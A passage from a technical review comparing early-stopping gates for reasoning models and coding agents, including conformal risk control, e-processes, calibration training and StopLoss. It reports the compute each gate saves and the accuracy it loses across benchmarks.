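| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Average of all 15 settings | 20.5% | 22.7% | 18.2% |

On average the learned gate is ahead by only 2.2 points, and with the correctness label it would be behind. The 18.2% is the mean of the 15 published values. LearnStop saved more than the static budget in seven settings and less in eight. In nine of the 15 settings, the same method saved more in nearly all the random divisions. That method was LearnStop in five settings and the static budget in four.

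The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get 18–41% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these questions doesn't lower accuracy, and the budget shortens every trace that exceeds its length. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the Qwen3 models get only 3–8% wrong. GPQA-Diamond also has many questions that the models can't solve, but the budget has to be longer there because, for one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models do solve, the answer settles only after 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A learned gate can let these traces run longer and stop others sooner.

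LearnStop's 14.5-point lead over the static budget on GPQA-Diamond overstates its advantage, because LearnStop lost 1.8% of questions and the static budget lost 1.0%. At equal actual risk, the lead would be about 3.7 points. With only 99 held-out questions, a difference of one lost question can decide whether a threshold passes.

Simpler gates did worse. Dong and colleagues certified four gates that each use a single signal, such as the probability of the answer or its repetition, and picked the one that used the least compute. That gate saved less than the static budget in 13 of 15 settings. A signal that is occasionally high for a wrong answer can meet a 5% target only with a very high threshold, and the gate then rarely stops a trace.

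Which option works better also depends on the risk target. As the target rose from 5% to 20%, the better option changed at least once in eight of the 15 settings. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B, the learned gate went from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 points ahead.

The savings above assume that the serving software keeps the trace in memory, so each intermediate answer adds only its own few tokens. When the interface charged for sending the trace again, at a quarter of the price of a generated token for each resent token, LearnStop with 14 checks saved nothing on either GSM8K or MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B. The static budget still saved about a quarter. Using fewer checks reduces this cost but also gives the gate fewer chances to stop.

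Since no choice is best everywhere, Dong and colleagues recommend certifying both types of gate on the operator's own questions, with half of the error level assigned to each, and using whichever saves more. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using LearnStop, but on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B the savings fell from 19.2% to 7.6%. At an error level of 2.5%, a threshold tested on 99 questions is certified only if it loses none of them.

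They also tried a gate that reads hidden states, as the probes in *Thought calibration* do. It applies a logistic regression to the vector at the last token of each checkpoint and asks for an answer only once it decides to stop. With Qwen3-8B it saved:

| Gate | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500, costly answers | MMLU-Pro, costly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static budget | 13.7% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 22.5% |
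| LearnStop | 25.2% | 26.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden-state gate | 14.1% | 18.9% | 9.5% | 14.7% |

The certificate also held for the hidden-state gate, with 2.2% and 3.3% of the questions lost, but the gate's scores were weak. Its AUROC was 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The New York University probe reached 0.84 for Llama-8B on MATH, though the comparison is rough because the labels and models differed. Part of the gap probably comes from reading the last token at arbitrary points in the trace, which was also the weakness of the linear probe in *Reasoning Theater*. The hidden-state gate has an advantage over LearnStop when each intermediate answer takes a lot of compute, because it needs only one.

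### When the questions change

A certificate covers only questions like those in the held-out set. Dong and colleagues tested gates certified on one benchmark by using them unchanged on another, with the same model, across 44 pairs of tasks. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded their 5% target in 18 pairs. In their worst cases, they lost 50.8% and 45.0% of the questions, respectively.

Most failures occurred when the gate moved from a task with shorter traces to one with longer traces. In the 22 pairs of this kind, the static budget exceeded the target loss in 17 and LearnStop in 16. With Qwen3-8B, for example, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 raised the loss to 22.6% for the static budget and 21.6% for LearnStop. In the 22 pairs that moved in the other direction, the static budget exceeded the target only once and LearnStop twice, but the gates were too cautious. The static budget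 saved 6.7%, while one certified on the new task would have saved 24.3%. Although LearnStop's features respond to each question, it stayed within the target no more reliably than the static budget.

Wang and colleagues' thresholds, by contrast, kept the risk below the target when moved between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. But moving from short to long problems within one dataset caused trouble for their lower threshold, whose shape depends on trace length.

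Repeating the test on held-out questions from the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairs, even with LearnStop's old classifier. The test needs at least 59 labelled questions, or 72 when choosing between the two types of gate, and considerably more to save many tokens. Noticing a change is harder, because an operator sees only the answers the gate returned and can't tell from them which questions the model would have solved with more reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest a regular audit in which the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

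### What a better score still adds

Dong and colleagues use quantiles of the scores as candidate thresholds, so recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function has no effect here, as with any tuned threshold. A score that separates safe from unsafe stopping points more clearly does help, because thresholds that stop earlier can then pass the test.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, try to produce such a score by changing the reasoning model itself. Their method, RLCM, adds a second reward to ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. At several points in a trace, the system forces the model to answer a number of times and records the share of correct answers. A probe learns to predict this share from the hidden state. The system then divides the points into those where at least half of the forced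 answers were correct, $\mathcal{B}^+$, and the rest, $\mathcal{B}^-$. If $C_b$ is the probe's score at point $b$, the added reward is

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^+|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}^+} C_b \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^-|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}^-} C_b$$

For example, mean scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.5. This reward trains the reasoning model to write traces in which the probe's scores separate good points from bad ones. The probe trains separately on its own loss.

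The reward mainly measures ranking. If a trace has points of both kinds, raising all scores by the same amount doesn't change the reward. Calibration comes from the probe's loss and, to some extent, from traces with only one kind of point. In those traces, the missing term counts as zero and the reward favours uniformly high or low scores. The researchers first tried a reward based on the Brier score, but giving it more weight improved either accuracy or calibration while worsening the other.

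Starting from R1-Qwen-7B, they compared RLCM with reinforcement learning on correct answers alone:

| Training | Accuracy, average of five benchmarks | ECE, average | ECE, MATH-500 | ECE, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Correct answers only | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.195 |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.133 | 0.123 |

RLCM kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and removed the damage to calibration. Its average ECE is only 0.01 better than the original model's. The ECE values for AIME 2025 are uncertain because it has just 30 problems.

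Wang, Zuo and colleagues also report that conformal risk control needed fewer tokens at the same risk target when it used the new scores. They attribute this to calibration, but a reward that widens the gap between good and bad points should also improve the ranking, and better ranking alone would let thresholds that stop earlier meet the target.

The new scores are still not accurate enough to replace a test on held-out questions. On MATH-500, all of the ECE comes from scores that are too low, and on AIME 2025 nearly all of it comes from scores that are too high. An operator who treated 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would stop too late on the easier problems and too early on the harder ones.

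*Conformal Thinking* points out that risk control would not be strictly necessary if a score were perfectly calibrated on the questions being served. An operator with only 40 labelled questions can't certify any early exit at a 5% target, but could still use calibrated scores to set a threshold without the guarantee. Changing the risk target would not require a new test either. Suppose a gate stops 60% of all traces and, at the points where it stops, the calibrated probability of losing a correct answer by stopping averages 2%. The expected lost-correct risk is 1.2%, and the operator can recompute it for any other threshold from unlabelled traces.

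Calibrated scores also distinguish between questions. A certified gate with a risk of 3% may lose 1% of the algebra questions and 15% of the geometry questions if geometry is rare enough. A user who receives a wrong answer early cannot tell that it is wrong. Dong and colleagues recommend keeping full reasoning available where wrong answers have serious consequences, and an estimate for each question would show where the extra computation is worthwhile.

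## Gates that check the score many times

An early-exit gate may check a trace's score dozens of times, but it stops at the first score that reaches its threshold. Suppose an estimator scores the intermediate answers in 200 traces, half of them easy and half hard. Each easy trace has nine checkpoints scored 0.9, all with correct answers. Each hard trace has only one, and its answer is wrong. Of the 1,000 answers scored 0.9, 900 are correct, so the estimator is perfectly calibrated at that score. But a gate that stops each trace at its first 0.9 returns 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, an accuracy of 50%.

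The easy traces supply most of the scored answers but only half of the exits. Giving every trace the same total weight would reveal the problem here, because average accuracy would drop to 50%. But equal weighting doesn't always help. If every trace had ten checkpoints scored 0.9, and only the first had a wrong answer, accuracy would be 90% under either weighting, yet the gate would exit with a wrong answer every time.

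In both examples, the score doesn't depend on whether the trace has already had a 0.9. An estimator that used this information in the first example would give 0.5 at the first such checkpoint and 1 at the later ones. More generally, if a score is accurate given all the information available to the gate so far, it is accurate wherever the gate stops, because the decision to stop uses only that information. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition, because it only requires accuracy on average over all cases with the same score. Kubaty and colleagues prove a related result for networks with several exits. Later exits predict better on average if each one keeps all the distinctions between inputs that earlier exits made, but calibrating each exit separately doesn't ensure that they do.

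### Calibration at the point of action

Researchers should therefore also measure calibration where the gate acts, using the test already described for the New York University probe, in which they fix the threshold in advance and then compare the mean exit score with the accuracy of the exits. In the first example, the mean exit score is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.5. For a gate that gives up on traces, they should record whether each abandoned trace would have failed if it had continued.

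The result holds only for that threshold and checking schedule, because changing either one changes where the gate stops. A useful report would list the mean exit score, the accuracy and the number of exits for several thresholds. Each question contributes only one case, so the cases are close to independent, but there are far fewer of them. At an accuracy of 90%, 200 exits give a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of less than about four points between the mean exit score and the accuracy could be chance.

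In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy when confidence first crossed a threshold, using five models and five benchmarks. They requested an answer after every reasoning step and used the geometric mean of its token probabilities as the confidence. When confidence first exceeded 0.95, the answer was wrong in 44% of cases on average, ranging from 28% on MATH-500 to 61% on AIME 2025. When a model first gave three identical answers in a row, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases. About 42% of the wrong answers at the confidence threshold came from traces that would have ended with a correct answer.

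Token confidence is not a trained correctness estimator, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of all answers above 0.95, so some of this gap may be ordinary overconfidence. The checking schedule also seems to matter. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, the first answer to cross the threshold was wrong 32% of the time. In the same paper, DEER, an existing gate that uses the same kind of confidence, reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for full reasoning. DEER checks only where the model is about to write "wait", which gives a premature answer fewer chances to pass.

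### E-processes

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, and a 64% chance of at least one if it is run 20 times on independent data. An e-process is a measure of evidence that can be checked any number of times while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a null hypothesis at every check. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is profitable on average, so the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the betting stops. Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 1. The same argument for any error level $\alpha$ gives Ville's inequality, where $E_t$ is the wealth after check $t$:

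$$\Pr\big(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\big) \le \alpha$$

In October 2026, Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, applied this idea to reasoning traces. Their gate, CES, requests an intermediate answer after each paragraph. It counts how many times in a row the model has given the same answer, up to eight, divides by eight and smooths the result. This is the stability signal $s_t$. CES then places two streams of bets on it:

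$$\phi_t^{\text{commit}} = s_t - e_t \qquad\qquad \phi_t^{\text{abstain}} = \text{sign}(s_{t-1} - s_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is a slow moving average of the signal. The commit stream gains when stability is above its trend, and the abstain stream gains when stability falls. At every check, each stream multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda_t\phi_t$. The stake $\lambda_t$ lies between 0 and ½ and depends only on earlier checks, as the proof requires. If the commit stream reaches $1/\alpha$, the system returns the current answer. If the abstain stream reaches its own limit first, the system abandons the trace and uses a fallback. If neither happens, the model finishes its reasoning.

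For example, if stability stays 0.5 above its trend and the stake is at its maximum, the commit stream's wealth grows by 25% per check. It passes the limit of 10 for $\alpha = 0.1$ after 11 checks, and the limit of 100 for $\alpha = 0.01$ after 21 checks.

"Calibration-free" means that the operator needs no held-out questions to set the limits, not that at most a share $\alpha$ of the exits are wrong. The null hypothesis for the commit stream is that stability doesn't tend to rise above its own trend. A model that keeps repeating a wrong answer violates this hypothesis just as clearly as one that repeats a correct answer. Lee and colleagues state this limitation and also prove a bound of $\alpha c$ that allows for an upward drift, where $c$ is an upper limit on the expected final wealth. In their data, $c$ for the commit stream was between 158 and 1,118, so the bound exceeds 1 even at $\alpha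 = 0.01$ and is uninformative.

The measured errors are correspondingly large. Across 12 combinations of three models and four mathematical datasets, early commits lost a correct answer on 26% of all questions at $\alpha = 0.1$ and on 13% at $\alpha = 0.01$. At the stricter setting, the loss ranged from 7% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 to 25% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. The same $\alpha$ therefore gives different error rates on different models and datasets.

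CES still makes good use of limited computation. The next table compares its accuracy over the 12 combinations with that of a static budget and of Wang and colleagues' two-threshold gate, which was given 50 held-out questions. For that gate, the table shows the best of three signals at each limit. Full reasoning reaches 72.6% accuracy.

| Share of full computation | Static budget | Wang and colleagues | CES |
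|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.7% | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| 70% | 54.8% | 54.7% | 56.6% |

The paper's main results, which count tokens, show a much larger lead of 57.4% against 44.1% at half the tokens. But the paper also reports that counting tokens with all the answer requests included changes the figures in the table by only one or two points. The main results therefore probably leave out at least some of these requests, which would add 45–85% to the tokens of a full trace. Most of the lead also depends on giving up early, since CES was at most 2.3 points ahead when both gates could only commit.

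The main practical advantage of CES is that it gave a clearly better trade-off between tokens and accuracy when Lee and colleagues set the conformal thresholds on one combination of model and dataset and reused them on others. However, each published accuracy is the best that any setting achieved within the limit, and an operator without labelled questions wouldn't know which $\alpha$ to choose.

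CES also benefits little from a calibrated score. Its commit stream responds when a signal rises above its own trend, so an estimator that gives 0.95 throughout provides almost no evidence for stopping. The model's confidence did worse than stability because it levels off near 1 once a trace is on track.

### An e-process for eventual success

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, test a more useful null hypothesis, that the run will succeed. Let $g_t$ be the probability of success given all the scores so far, and $\pi$ the overall success rate. Their measure of evidence is

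$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If $g_t$ is accurate given the whole history of scores, $M_t$ averages 1 among runs that succeed, so Ville's inequality applies. With a success rate of 70% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the gate stops a run once $M_t$ reaches 20, which happens when $g_t$ falls to about 0.10. The gate then stops at most 5% of the successful runs, however often it checks.

Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated a verifier with isotonic regression and stopped a run whenever its score fell below the target error rate, but this stopped more successful runs than the target allowed. Repeated checking is only part of the explanation, because the threshold also ignores the success rate. In their example, 99% of runs have a calibrated score of 0.005 and the other 1% have a calibrated score of 0.5. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 discards about half of all successful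 runs after a single check.

A version that estimated $g_t$ with logistic regression and relied on a variant of Ville's inequality also exceeded the target on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. The final method therefore sets its threshold from held-out data. It records the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful run, then places the threshold high enough among these maxima to allow for sampling error. With a target of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the gate stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. The same threshold rule applied to the verifier's raw scores stopped only 12% and 36%.

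### StopLoss

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) also uses run maxima, in this case to stop software agents that are likely to fail. An agent works on a task by issuing commands and reading their output, and it succeeds if its work passes hidden tests at the end. The predictor is an ensemble of five fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters each. They are given the step number and the last three actions with their results, and they output a failure score. Their training labels come from final outcomes, so every excerpt from a failed run is labeled as a reason to stop. The gate checks the score every three steps, starting at step 5.

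To set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers used 90 successful runs with 348 checks in total. They recorded each run's highest score and placed the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. The gate then stops at most four of the 90 runs, which is within the 5% limit of 4.5 runs. If they had instead let 5% of the checks exceed the threshold, the gate could have stopped up to 17 runs, or 19%.

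This rule does not account for sampling error. If new runs resemble the old ones, a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 91 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top five is 5/91, or 5.5%. A conformal rule would allow only three of the 90 runs to exceed the threshold. Learn-then-Test, which also counts errors per run, would allow none at a 5% error level.

The researchers tested StopLoss on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 from SWE-bench Pro, two sets of tasks from real software projects. They compared the cost per solved task with that of letting every run finish:

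| Tasks and agent | Cost per solved task | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 27.8% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 8.4% | 19.8% |

On Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gate never stopped a run, so it only added to the cost. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped 27.8% of the successful runs, more than five times the target. Total spending fell by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks also fell, from 144 to 104. Cost per solved task is a reasonable measure when all solved tasks are equally valuable, but not for someone who needs a particular bug fixed.

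The score overstated the risk of failure in the runs the gate stopped. On Pro, the gate stopped 70 GPT-5.6 Luna runs, each with a failure score of at least 0.876, but only 30 of them (43%) would have failed, compared with 32% of all runs. One likely cause is the imbalance described in the opening example. Failed runs tend to be longer, so each supplies more training excerpts, which pushes the scores up.

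Longer runs on Pro can explain only a small part of the increase in wrongly stopped runs, though Liang and colleagues suggest they contributed by giving the gate more checks. The median successful run has 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so the gate checks it three times on Verified and four times on Pro. If each check had the same independent risk as on Verified, it would take nearly 100 checks to stop 27.8% of the successful runs. Most of the increase must come from higher scores on the new tasks.

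The predictor is cheap but discriminates only modestly, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62 among checks at similar accumulated cost. On Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, its checks cost $0.44, while the complete runs cost $28.44. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model acting as judge, ranked failures slightly better, but its checks cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. The paper does not compare costs with a fixed limit on the number of steps, which might also save money because failed runs were longer in all four settings.

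### Maxima for unanswerable questions

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, first posted in February, use the conformal version of this threshold. Their gate stops reasoning on questions that lack the information needed for an answer. Every 250 tokens, it computes how densely the trace contains phrases such as "impossible to determine". From $n$ traces on answerable questions, it takes the maximum density of each and sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

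$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

If new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the chance of stopping on an answerable question is at most $\alpha$ over all checks combined. As with conformal risk control, this guarantee holds only on average over held-out sets.

Xie and colleagues set the threshold on GSM8K with a 5% target and tested 12 models on four other sets of mathematical questions. On average, the gate stopped 2.6–5.5% of answerable questions and 49–75% of unanswerable ones, depending on the set. They also tested a hidden-state probe that predicts whether a question is unanswerable, and set its threshold from its maximum score on each trace. On the two sets that differed most from GSM8K, the probe stopped 31–41% of answerable questions for two 14-billion-parameter models. Using maxima accounted for the repeated checks, but not for the probe's higher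 scores on unfamiliar questions.
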